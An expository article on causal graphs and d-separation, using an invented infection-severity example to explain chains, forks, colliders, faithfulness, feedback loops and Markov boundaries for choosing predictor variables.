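# Causal graphs and d-separation: which variables a predictor can rely on

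## Causal graphs and the problem of choosing what to predict from

A causal graph is a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these graphs to state their assumptions about how a set of measurements came about and to work out what those assumptions imply. For prediction, they can apply a rule called d-separation to the graph to find which variables give no further information about an outcome once the values of certain others are known.

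People building a predictor usually have more variables than they need, and some of those variables may mislead once the predictor is used somewhere other than where the data were collected. For example, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) uses measurements from intensive-care patients' first 48 hours to predict which patients would die in hospital. Some features described the patient's body, such as the latest blood pressure and creatinine and how these had changed over the two days. Others described how often and when staff took each measurement, which can be informative because staff may check a patient more often when they are worried.

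Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from a single institution. On 21,682 later patients from the same institution, the timing features lowered the log loss (a penalty that shrinks as a model gives more probability to what actually happened) by 0.0056. On 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in a separate database, they gave no clear gain, and the log loss rose by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to +0.0036). The features describing how the body had changed lowered the log loss by about 0.014 in both groups. When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital records, the timing features helped again. Measuring habits therefore did carry information about death in those hospitals, but the link the models had learned at the first institution did not transfer well. Patients and record systems also differed between the databases, so the comparison cannot show that measuring habits account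 for all of the lost benefit.

Choosing what to predict from involves two questions. The first is which variables are sufficient, so that adding any others would not improve the prediction. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan and Liu (2026) observe that under standard assumptions a smallest sufficient set exists, called the Markov boundary, and that people still train modern regression models on every column of the table. The second question is which variables will remain useful after conditions change. This is harder to answer because the data from the original setting may contain no trace of the change.

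### Parents, children, spouses and paths

In an invented example, a doctor wants to predict a target variable, the severity of a patient's infection (Y). Household crowding (G) affects exposure to the germ (C), and exposure affects severity. Severity affects fever (A) and the level of a laboratory marker in the blood (B). The marker also depends on kidney function (D), scored so that higher numbers mean worse function. The arrows are G → C → Y → A and Y → B ← D.

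This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which means that following the arrows from any variable never leads back to it (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). C is a parent of Y because an arrow runs from C into Y, and A and B are children of Y. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows, so G's descendants include C, Y, A and B. A variable's spouses are the "other parents" of its children (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*). D is a spouse of Y because both have arrows into B. A path is a sequence of distinct variables in which an arrow joins each to the next, in either direction. G → C → Y → B ← D is therefore a path from crowding to kidney function, although no causal influence runs along the whole of it.

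The missing arrows in a causal graph matter more than the ones present, because an arrow allows for an influence of any strength, even a very weak one, while a missing arrow is a claim that there is no direct influence. For this reason, Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, locates a causal diagram's assumptions in its missing links. The example has no arrow from Y to D, which means assuming that the infection does not affect the kidneys. Severe infections can injure the kidneys, so a clinician drawing this graph for use would probably want the arrow, but the example omits it for simplicity.

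The two arrows into B have a real counterpart in procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors use when they suspect a bacterial infection of the bloodstream. Park, Nakasone and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Relationship Between Renal Function and Procalcitonin*, examined 14,431 blood cultures from 2,832 patients and counted how often the marker reached the usual cutoff of 0.5 nanograms per millilitre. Among patients with normal kidney function, it did so in 47.0% of the cultures that grew bacteria and 27.6% of those that did not. Among patients with severe kidney dysfunction, the figures were 91.7% and 84.0%. A high reading can come from infection, failing kidneys or both, so a doctor who ignores the kidneys will misread it. These associations in hospital records do not by themselves establish the arrows, but they are what one would expect if the arrows were there.

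### The equations behind the arrows

A graph shows which variables depend directly on which, but not how. A structural causal model specifies how by giving each variable an equation that computes its value from its parents and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence that the modeller leaves unexplained. The equations for the example are as follows.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
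|---|---|---|
| G | household crowding | G = noise |
| C | exposure | C = G + e |
| Y | severity of the infection (target) | Y = C + e |
| A | fever | A = Y + e |
| D | kidney function | D = noise |
| B | laboratory marker | B = Y + D + E + e |

Each e is a separate noise term. G, D and all the e's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero therefore means average, and a negative severity means an infection milder than average. E stands for the hospital. It equals 0 in the hospital that supplied the training data and may take another value in other hospitals.

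A patient with G = 1 and exposure noise of −0.5 has C = 0.5. Severity noise of 1 then gives Y = 1.5. If the patient's kidneys work well (D = −1) and the marker's own noise is 0.3, then in the training hospital B = 1.5 − 1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. The infection is much worse than one would predict from the marker alone.

Each of these equations means that the left side is computed from the right. Ordinary algebra allows A = Y + e to be rewritten as Y = A − e, but read the same way, the second equation would make fever a cause of infection. The geneticist Sewall Wright met this problem in the 1920s when he wrote linear equations for causes and effects. Pearl recounts that Wright added a diagram with arrows to record the direction of causation, which the algebra did not preserve.

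The independence of the noise terms is an assumption too. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) tie it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, some variable causes both and accounts for the dependence. That variable may be one of the two. Dependent noise terms would mean that the graph omits a common cause. In their example, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, and economic development might drive both. Data on storks and births alone can't distinguish that graph from one in which storks bring babies, or one in which babies attract storks.

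If economic development explained the whole association, storks and births would be conditionally independent given development. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when learning X does not change the probabilities of Y for anyone who already knows Z, or in symbols P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). In the infection example, severity is independent of crowding given exposure, because severity Y equals exposure C plus a noise term that is independent of crowding G. Asking how many people share the house therefore tells a doctor something about severity if the exposure is unknown, but nothing more once it is known.

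Independent noise also lets the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values, break up into one factor per variable. Each factor is the probability of a variable given its parents:

P(G, C, Y, A, D, B) = P(G) · P(C | G) · P(Y | C) · P(A | Y) · P(D) · P(B | Y, D)

with E held at its value for the hospital in question. The general form is P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ). The saving is easy to count. If all six variables were yes-or-no, a full table of their joint probabilities would need 63 separate numbers, while these factors need 12.

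### Interventions and environments

Probability theory allows many other ways to factorise a joint distribution. For example, one could start with fever and write the probability of severity given fever. The causal factorisation differs from the others in how it behaves when something in the world changes.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a doctor could set a patient's fever to 2 by acting on temperature alone. The equation A = Y + e becomes A = 2, and Y stays the same. Pearl writes the resulting distribution of Y as P(Y | do(A = 2)), to distinguish it from P(Y | A = 2), the distribution among patients who happen to have a fever of 2. In the example, fever has variance 4 and its covariance with severity is 3, so patients with an observed fever of 2 have an average severity of ¾ × 2 = 1.5, while patients whose fever the doctor has set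 to 2 have an average severity of 0, the same as the whole population. Setting exposure does change the distribution of severity. Under do(C = 0), the severity equation becomes Y = e, and the variance of severity drops from 3 to 1.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. A soft intervention changes the function or noise that determines the variable without fixing its value, as when a laboratory adopts a new test kit that gives higher readings for the same blood.

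All this assumes that an equation stays the same when someone changes neighbouring equations, a property that economists named autonomy. This assumption can fail, and Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes the outcome's own equation by changing how patients behave or how they report the outcome.

Where autonomy holds, what is learned about one causal factor in one place can be reused in another, even if other factors differ. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, which are at different altitudes, so the joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same. The distribution of altitude given temperature is less stable because it depends on where each country put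 its stations. From cases like this, they hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors, while many factors may change at once in a factorisation that ignores the causal order. The hypothesis describes a tendency, and a move from one hospital to another could in principle change every causal factor.

Each such setting is an environment, with its own distribution of the same variables. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) include both environments that an experimenter creates on purpose and those that arise from interventions nobody controlled or even identified. In the infection example, the environments are hospitals, and E appears only in the equation for B. A hospital with a differently calibrated laboratory has a nonzero E, and of the six factors above, only P(B | Y, D) changes.

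### Predicting an outcome and changing it

People new to causal graphs often expect to use them to estimate how much an action would change an outcome, which is a different aim from prediction. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) found that the two aims were widely confused in statistical practice. In the notation of *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the goal of prediction is to find the function f that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where ℓ measures how bad a wrong guess is. The goal of a typical causal analysis is to find E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between the outcome with a treatment and the outcome without it.

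Predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of a treatment call for different variables. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention*, use the example of dangerous blood clots in cancer patients. To predict who will develop a clot, an earlier research team had narrowed twenty candidate variables to tumour site and the concentration of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer is useful for prediction even though it does not cause clots. To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk, Arnold and colleagues would instead include age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, which in their graph affect both the treatment and the risk. They would leave out platelet count, however well it predicts clots, because chemotherapy affects the risk partly through it.

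The same thing happens in the infection example. Exposure raises severity one for one, and a regression of Y on C alone recovers this effect. Adding fever to the regression changes the best prediction to ½C + ½A. This prediction is better because fever gives information about severity that exposure does not, but anyone who read the new coefficient on exposure as the benefit of reducing exposure would understate that benefit by half.

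Such mistakes can even reverse a conclusion. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) discuss adjusting for birthweight when estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, which makes smoking look protective. Birthweight is strongly associated with infant death, but smoking affects birthweight, and adjusting for it introduces bias. They also point out that an earlier hospital stay helps predict death in patients with heart failure, but nobody would stop admitting patients for that reason.

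Hernán and colleagues think the deeper difference between prediction and causal estimation is what the analyst has to know. Once someone has chosen the inputs and the output, data from the population under study are enough to build a predictor and measure its accuracy in that population. A causal estimate needs assumptions about what causes what, and the analyst cannot check it in the same way by computing a score from observational data.

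Prediction in a new environment falls between these two tasks. The doctor at the second hospital wants only a good guess at severity and doesn't plan to change anything, but a predictor that was accurate at the first hospital may not be accurate at the second. Pearl argues that the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution will change when outside conditions do, and that this information has to come from causal assumptions about which relationships stay the same. E is always 0 in the training hospital, so however many patients the doctors there record, they cannot learn from their data that the equation for the marker will change at the next hospital while the equation for fever will not.

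## Reading conditional independence from a graph with d-separation

A doctor who trusts the infection graph can use it to work out which measurements carry information about each other, without looking at the equations. Information can pass between two variables only along the paths that join them. Each variable in the middle of a path is the center of a chain, where the arrows run through it in one direction (→ →), a fork, where both arrows leave it (← →), or a collider, where both arrows enter it (→ ←). Knowing the middle variable blocks information through a chain or a fork, but lets information through a collider, which otherwise blocks it.

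### Chains, forks and colliders

The path from crowding to severity, G → C → Y, is a chain. The equations imply that crowding helps predict severity only when the exposure is unknown. The correlation between G and Y is 0.58 overall and 0 among patients with the same exposure.

Fever and the laboratory marker are the two ends of a fork, A ← Y → B. Neither affects the other, but their correlation is 0.67 because a severe infection raises both. Among patients whose infections are equally severe, the correlation is 0, because fever then varies only with its own noise, while the marker varies with kidney function and a separate noise term.

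Severity and kidney function meet at a collider, Y → B ← D, which reverses the pattern. The two are independent across all patients, but among patients with the same marker reading they have a correlation of −0.61, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. For example, if the marker reads 3, the best guess at severity is 1.8. If the doctor then learns that the kidneys work badly (D = 2), the best guess falls to 0.75, and if they work well (D = −1), it rises to 3. Given both values, the best guess is ¾(B − D).

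The same thing happens with yes-or-no variables. Richard Scheines's undated tutorial *D-separation* repeats an example from Pearl in which a car won't start if its battery is dead or its tank is empty. Suppose each fault is present one day in ten, independently of the other, and nothing else stops the car. Before anyone turns the key, checking the tank gives no information about the battery. Once the car fails to start, the probability of a dead battery rises from 10% to 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the driver then finds fuel in the tank, the probability rises to 100%. If the tank is empty, it falls back to 10% because the empty tank already accounts for the failure, an effect researchers call explaining away.

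The factorisation of the joint distribution shows why colliders behave like this. For Y, D and B it is P(Y) · P(D) · P(B | Y, D). A doctor who has not seen the marker sums this product over all possible values of B. For any given Y and D, the values of P(B | Y, D) add up to 1, so the sum is P(Y) · P(D), which means Y and D are independent. If the doctor has seen B = 3, the factor P(B = 3 | Y, D) remains, and it depends on Y and D together.

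Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose a clerk copies the marker reading into another record with random errors, so that R = B + e, and the doctor sees only R. Among patients with the same R, the correlation between severity and kidney function is −0.45, which is closer to zero than −0.61 because R measures the marker only roughly. According to Scheines, the philosopher David Papineau was the first to understand colliders, in 1985, and nobody before Pearl and his colleagues understood the role of descendants.

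This means a variable that doesn't improve a prediction by itself can improve it when combined with another variable. Kidney function alone leaves the variance of severity at 3. The marker alone reduces it to 1.2, and adding kidney function reduces it to 0.75. Screening the candidate variables one at a time would discard kidney function.

### The definition

Sewall Wright's diagrams implied that certain correlations must be zero. In the 1950s and 1960s, Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock worked out which ones for particular graphs. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl, Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a rule that works for every directed acyclic graph while looking for efficient ways to store uncertain knowledge in computers. Many conference papers from this period are dated 2013 because they went online only then. One of them, *On the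 Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), was first presented in 1988 and credits the rule to a 1985 paper by Pearl.

Let Z be the set of known variables. Z blocks a path if at least one of the following is true:

- The path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z.
- The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Otherwise, the variables are d-connected given Z. Z d-separates two sets of variables if it d-separates every member of one from every member of the other. The "d" stands for "directional".

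The table applies the rule to the infection graph. The last column gives the correlation, calculated from the equations, among patients with the same values of the known variables.

| Variables | Known | Path | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and Y | nothing | D → B ← Y | closed at B | 0 |
| D and Y | B | D → B ← Y | open | −0.61 |
| D and A | B | D → B ← Y → A | open | −0.45 |
| D and A | B, Y | D → B ← Y → A | closed at Y | 0 |
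| G and D | B | G → C → Y → B ← D | open | −0.25 |
| G and D | B, C | G → C → Y → B ← D | closed at C | 0 |
| G and A | C | G → C → Y → A | closed at C | 0 |

The fifth row is the least intuitive. Household crowding is unrelated to kidney function, but once a doctor has seen a high marker reading, learning that the patient lives in a crowded house makes infection a more likely explanation and so makes poor kidney function less likely.

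Only one path joins any two variables in this graph, so the checks are short. If the clinician added the arrow from severity to kidney function that the example leaves out, there would be two paths between Y and D. One would be the arrow itself, which has no middle variable, so no set of known variables could block it and d-separate Y and D.

We can also use the rule to find which coefficients in a linear regression must be zero. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*, has a graph with the path x → r → s → t ← u → v → y and an extra arrow t → p. Suppose we regress y on p, r and x. Knowing p opens the collider at t, because p is its descendant, but knowing r closes the chain at r. The coefficient on x must therefore be zero, however strong the arrows are. The coefficients on p and r will generally not be zero.

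### Checking separation in a large graph

A large graph can have far too many paths to check one by one. In 1990 a second group found a criterion that avoids listing them. Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues (1990), in *Independence properties of directed markov fields*, showed that it is equivalent to Pearl's. To find out whether Z separates X from Y:

1. Keep only X, Y, the variables in Z, and the ancestors of all of these. Delete everything else.
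2. Wherever two variables have a child in common and no arrow between them, join them with a line.
3. Remove all the arrowheads.
4. Delete the variables in Z. If no route is left between X and Y, Z d-separates them. If a route is left, it does not.

Statisticians call the graph after step 3 the moral graph, because step 2 marries the parents.

Suppose we want to know whether exposure C and kidney function D are independent given the marker B. Step 1 keeps C, D and B, along with G and Y, which are ancestors of B, and deletes fever. Step 2 joins Y and D, because both are parents of B. After step 3 the lines are G–C, C–Y, Y–B, D–B and Y–D. Step 4 deletes B, which leaves the route C–Y–D, so the answer is no. If the doctor also knew the severity Y, step 4 would delete Y too, which would break the route. If the doctor knew neither B nor Y, step 1 would keep only C, D and G, and no line would connect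 D to C or G.

Step 1 is safe for the same reason that an unseen collider has no effect. The probabilities of an unobserved variable add up to 1, so its factor drops out of the calculation if the variable is not an ancestor of anything in the question. The proof in the University of Oxford's *Chapter 6 Directed Graphical Models* first restricts the factorisation to the ancestors. It then uses the fact that each remaining factor involves only a variable and its parents, all of which the moral graph joins to one another.

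*d-Separation*, a 1989 paper by Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), describes a fast method that starts at one variable and follows all open paths outward at once. It finds every variable d-connected to the starting point in time proportional to the number of arrows. Checking a single question with the moral graph can take time proportional to the square of the number of variables, because that graph can contain a line for nearly every pair of variables. The difference disappears if the number of parents per variable has a fixed limit.

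Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, first published in 1998, turned the search into a game with a bouncing ball. The ball starts at the target and behaves as follows:

- At an unknown variable, a ball from a parent rolls on to the children. A ball from a child goes to all the parents and all the children.
- At a known variable, a ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents. A ball from a child stops.

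We can also use the ball to find known variables that the prediction does not need. If a doctor knows only exposure and crowding, a ball starting at severity stops at C and never reaches G, so the doctor did not need to ask about crowding.

### What the theorems guarantee

The d-separation rule is provably sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. This holds regardless of the strengths of the arrows, the shapes of the functions and the distributions of the noise.

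*Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), another paper from 1988, proved soundness from four simple properties of irrelevance. One is symmetry, meaning that if learning X doesn't help predict Y, then learning Y doesn't help predict X. Another is that if X and W together are irrelevant to Y, then X alone is irrelevant to Y too. The proof adds variables to the graph one at a time, causes before effects, and uses the four properties to show that soundness still holds after each addition. Because it uses no other facts about probability, it also applies to other relations with these properties, including a type of dependency between database columns.

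Soundness alone is not enough, since a rule that never reported any independence would also be sound. Geiger and Pearl proved that d-separation is also complete, meaning that for every d-connection there is at least one distribution that factorises according to the graph and in which the variables are dependent. The variables need not be dependent in every such distribution, because an arrow permits an influence without guaranteeing one. To construct a distribution in which they are dependent, Geiger and Pearl deleted arrows until little more than a single open path was left, then gave each remaining arrow the same nonzero correlation. A graphical rule that reported more independences than d-separation would therefore sometimes be wrong. They also combined distributions constructed this way into a single one that has exactly the independences that d-separation reports.

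Their construction left open whether this single distribution could be of an ordinary kind, such as one over yes-or-no variables. The 1995 paper *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013) showed that it could. It also showed that drawing a graph's probability tables at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of producing an independence that the graph does not imply. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved the same for linear models with normally distributed noise.

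*Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) characterizes d-separation without using probability. It treats a structural causal model as a kind of program and uses an idea from computer security, where a program keeps an input secret if changing that input never changes the public output. From this idea, the paper defines separation purely by how values propagate through the graph, and it proves that this definition is equivalent to d-separation. The proof was checked with the proof assistant Rocq. This result supports the view that d-separation describes the structure of the mechanisms, while an independence in a particular distribution can also arise by accident.

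By soundness, someone building a predictor who is sure of the graph can drop a d-separated variable without looking at any data. Completeness implies only that a d-connected variable may be informative. Inferring the graph from independences in data requires a further assumption.

### Faithfulness and cancelling routes

That assumption, called faithfulness, is that the distribution has no conditional independences beyond those that d-separation implies. It can fail when a cause affects a variable along two paths whose effects cancel.

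Suppose the doctors in the infection example start giving a fever-reducing drug, with larger doses for sicker patients. The dose is T = Y + e, and fever becomes A = Y − T + e, with a new noise term in each equation. Severity now raises fever directly and lowers it through the drug. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels Y and leaves fever equal to the difference between the two noise terms. Fever is therefore independent of severity, even though an arrow runs from Y to A.

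Fever helps a doctor predict severity only if the doctor also knows the dose. Of two patients given the same dose, the one with a fever is probably sicker. Knowing the dose alone reduces the variance of severity from 3 to 0.75, and knowing both the dose and fever reduces it to 0.43.

*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives a more familiar case, in which someone opens a window, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at the same temperature. Shachter has an example with no cancelling routes, in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at 50%, although the two coins together determine the result. If the second coin landed heads 60% of the time, the chance of winning would be 60% after seeing heads on the first coin and 40% after seeing tails.

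These cases occur only at exact parameter values. If each unit of the drug lowers fever by b instead of 1, the covariance between severity and fever is 3(1 − b), which is zero only at b = 1. Meek's proof rests on the same observation, that any independence the graph does not imply requires the parameters to satisfy a polynomial equation, and the solutions take up no volume in the space of all parameters. Boeken and colleagues extend the conclusion to all distributions that factorise according to a graph. They define rarity differently, showing that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it and that every faithful one has a neighbourhood containing only faithful ones.

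This argument is less reassuring when people choose the parameters deliberately, because it assumes that the parameters are spread smoothly over a range. An engineer who designs a thermostat aims for the cancellation, and so do doctors who adjust a dose until the fever is gone.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Meek suggested that the harder problem for learning from data was distributions that are almost unfaithful. If b = 0.9 in the fever example, the distribution is faithful and the correlation between severity and fever is 0.13. A standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about three times in four with 100 patients, but would nearly always detect it with 1,000. If b = 0.99, the correlation is only 0.012, and even a 50% chance of detecting it would require about 25,000 patients.

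At any sample size, the test fails if b is close enough to 1. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, discuss the consequences for methods that infer causal effects from independence tests when the order of the variables is unknown. For any particular faithful distribution, the error goes to zero as the sample grows, but nobody can bound the worst-case error at a given sample size. Zhang and Spirtes proposed the stronger assumption that, whichever other variables are known, every d-connected pair has a correlation larger than some fixed number λ in absolute value. Under this assumption, the worst-case error in recovering the graph's structure can be bounded.

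Strong faithfulness is much less plausible than plain faithfulness, because its exceptions do take up volume. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) calculates lower bounds on their share of the volume for linear models whose coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For λ = 0.01 and a tree whose arrows spread out from a single root, the share is at least 9% with ten variables and at least 63% with a hundred. A tree has only one route between any two variables, so routes can't cancel, and these failures come from weak arrows. If the ten variables form a ring instead, with two routes between each pair, the share is at least 37%.

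The exact shares depend on the range of the coefficients, and a wider range gives lower minimums. But detecting a correlation of 0.01 even half the time takes about 38,000 observations, so methods that build a graph from independence tests will often make mistakes when there are many variables.

Overlooking a correlation of 0.01 between fever and severity does little harm when predicting in the same hospital, if fever is the only measurement available. It is riskier in another hospital. If that hospital used a drug half as strong (b = 0.5), the correlation would be 0.61. The first hospital's data look the same whether an independence follows from d-separation or comes from cancellation. The first kind survives any change in the coefficients as long as the graph stays the same, but the second usually does not.

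### Deterministic relations and feedback loops

Faithfulness also fails when some variables are exact functions of others. Suppose a clinic calculates body mass index from height and weight, and uses the index both to set a drug dose and to decide whether to refer a patient to a dietitian. The dose and the referral are the ends of a fork with the index in the middle. If the doctor knows height and weight but has not looked up the index, d-separation treats the fork as open. But height and weight determine the index, so the dose gives no further information about the referral.

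D-separation misses an independence that holds here, so the rule is no longer complete, though it is still sound. Geiger and Pearl describe an enhanced version, ID-separation, which also blocks a path at any variable that the known variables determine. In Shachter's version, a variable counts as determined if it is an exact function of its parents and all of them are known or determined. This still misses some independences. If a record contained an exact copy of the infection's severity, Y, the copy would determine Y, so fever and the marker would be independent given the copy. The rule misses this because Y is the copy's parent, and the rule works only from parents to children.

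Feedback loops can cause a more serious failure, in which d-separation reports an independence that does not exist. For example, let the price of a good (M) and the quantity supplied (N) affect each other, while U affects only the price and V only the quantity:

M = U · N + e₁ and N = V · M + e₂

U, V and the noise terms are independent, and U and V lie between −1 and 1. Two paths connect U to V: U → M → N ← V and U → M ← N ← V. If M and N are both known, M blocks the first path and N blocks the second, because each is the middle of a chain on that path. By the d-separation criterion, U and V are therefore independent given M and N.

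The joint density of the four variables is the product of the densities of U and V, the density of e₁ at M − U · N, the density of e₂ at N − V · M, and the factor 1 − U · V, which comes from solving the two equations together. Once M and N are fixed, each of the first four factors involves only U or only V. The last factor involves both and can't be written as a function of U times a function of V, so U and V are dependent given M and N.

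If the equations were linear, with M = U + aN + e₁ and N = V + bM + e₂, the last factor would be the constant 1 − ab and the independence would hold. This agrees with Spirtes's 1994 proof, reported by Scheines, that d-separation is correct for linear models with loops.

For loops in general, researchers use a more conservative rule called σ-separation (sigma-separation), and for hidden common causes they use an extension called m-separation. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) defines σ-separation using strongly connected components. A variable's component consists of the variable itself and every other variable that it both affects and is affected by, directly or indirectly. Here, price and quantity form one component, while U and V each form their own.

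σ-separation treats colliders the same way d-separation does, but a known variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path only if one of its arrows on that path points to a variable outside its own component. On the path U → M → N ← V, the arrow out of M points to N, which is in the same component, so knowing M does not block the path. Knowing N opens the collider, so σ-separation correctly leaves U and V connected when M and N are both known. In a graph without loops, every component contains a single variable, so the two rules always agree.

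## The smallest sufficient set when every variable is observed

D-separation can also identify the smallest set of measurements a doctor needs to predict severity as well as possible. A set of variables S is a Markov blanket of the target Y if, given S, all variables outside S are independent of Y. The set of all variables except Y is always a Markov blanket, because no other variables remain outside it. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that stops being one if any of its variables are removed. Pearl introduced both terms in 1988, but many later papers, including *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning* (Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008), use "Markov blanket" for the minimal set.

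When every variable in the graph is observed, the Markov boundary of Y consists of its parents, children and spouses. For severity, the boundary contains exposure (C), fever (A), the marker (B) and kidney function (D), and excludes only household crowding (G).

### Why parents, children and spouses are enough

Suppose the doctor knows all the parents, children and spouses of Y, and let W be any other variable. A path from Y to W can start in three ways:

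- It goes to a parent P (Y ← P). An arrow runs out of P into Y, so P is not a collider on this path. P is known and blocks the path.
- It goes to a child K and leaves along an arrow out of K (Y → K →). K is the middle of a chain and is known, so it blocks the path.
- It goes to a child K and leaves against an arrow into K (Y → K ← S). Knowing K opens the collider. But S is another parent of K, which makes it a spouse of Y, so S is known too. An arrow runs out of S into K, so S is not a collider and it blocks the path.

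Every path to W is therefore blocked, so the set is a Markov blanket. No member can be removed. An arrow joins Y to each parent and child, and conditioning on other variables cannot block it, so every set that d-separates Y from the rest must include the parents and children. Including a child K opens the path Y → K ← S to each spouse S, so the set must include the spouses too.

By soundness, these variables are always sufficient. Faithfulness guarantees that each of them is also necessary.

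Pellet and Elisseeff connect this to terms from feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a table to give a model. A variable is strongly relevant if it changes the distribution of Y even when all the other variables are known. It is weakly relevant if it changes that distribution only when some of the others are unknown. In a faithful distribution, the strongly relevant variables are exactly the Markov boundary. In the infection example, crowding is only weakly relevant, while kidney function is strongly relevant even though it is uninformative by itself.

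### Prediction errors in the training hospital

In the training hospital, where E = 0, the equations give the best prediction of severity from any set of measurements. They also give that prediction's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual severity.

| Known variables | Best prediction of severity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3 |
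| D | 0 | 3 |
| C | C | 1 |
| C, A | ½C + ½A | 0.5 |
| C, A, D | ½C + ½A | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.4C + 0.4A + 0.2B | 0.4 |
| C, A, B, D | ⅓(C + A + B − D) | 1/3 |
| C, A, B, D, G | ⅓(C + A + B − D) | 1/3 |

We can check these errors by treating each measurement as a noisy reading of severity. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and the precisions of independent readings add. Exposure differs from severity by noise with variance 1, so its precision is 1. Fever also has noise with variance 1, which brings the total precision to 2 and the error to 1/2.

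If a doctor doesn't know the kidney function D, it acts as extra noise in the marker B. The noise variance is then 2, so the marker adds only ½ to the precision. The total precision is 2.5, and the error is 1/2.5 = 0.4. A doctor who knows D can subtract it from B, which leaves severity plus noise with variance 1. This raises the total precision to 3 and lowers the error to 1/3.

Kidney function (D) helps here only by correcting the marker, so adding it to exposure and fever leaves the error at 0.5. In the full prediction, D has a coefficient of −⅓, although it has no effect on severity.

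The patient described earlier had an exposure of 0.5, a kidney score of −1, a marker reading of 0.8 and a true severity of 1.5. If the patient's fever is 1.3, the best prediction without kidney function is 0.88. Adding kidney function raises the prediction to 1.2, because 0.8 is a high marker reading for someone whose kidneys work well.

### Why no other set predicts better

Wan and Liu prove that no set of variables predicts Y with a lower mean squared error than the Markov boundary does. Let X be all the variables other than Y, M the boundary, and S any subset of X. The best prediction from S is the conditional mean E[Y | X_S], and R(S) denotes its mean squared error.

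1. Given the boundary, the remaining variables are uninformative about Y, so E[Y | X] = E[Y | X_M].
2. The leftover Y − E[Y | X] averages zero at every value of X, so it is uncorrelated with every function of X.
3. The error of the prediction from S is this leftover plus the difference E[Y | X_M] − E[Y | X_S]. The difference is a function of X, so the cross term disappears when we square the sum and take the average.

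The result is

R(S) = R(M) + E[(E[Y | X_M] − E[Y | X_S])²]

The last term is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. For S = {C}, the formula gives 1 = 1/3 + 2/3, where 2/3 is the mean squared difference between the prediction from exposure alone and the prediction from the whole boundary.

Wan and Liu also prove that, under some extra conditions, every set with the lowest possible error contains the whole boundary. One condition is that each boundary variable affects the conditional mean of Y. It would fail if severity had no children in the graph and a patient's age affected how widely severity varied but not its average. Age would then belong to the boundary, and a doctor would need it to estimate the chance of an extremely severe infection, but it could not reduce the mean squared error.

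### When there is more than one boundary

A faithful distribution has exactly one Markov boundary, but Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues write in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (2013) that data with several boundaries are common in practice. This usually happens because different variables carry the same information.

Suppose the hospital's software copies each fever reading into a second column, A′. Then {C, A, B, D} and {C, A′, B, D} are both Markov boundaries of severity. Neither column adds information about severity once the other is known, so neither is strongly relevant any more. A method that kept only strongly relevant variables would drop both columns, and the error would rise from 1/3 to 0.5.

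Two variables can carry the same information about a target without being copies. For example, suppose a disease depends on whether the activity of gene 1 is high. Gene 2's activity is high exactly when gene 1's is, and is otherwise low or medium at random. Either gene then carries as much information about the disease as the two together, although neither determines the other's exact level. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, construct a network of this kind, in which a third gene forms a boundary with either of two interchangeable ones. More data would not settle which boundary to use, because both remain optimal in an infinite sample.

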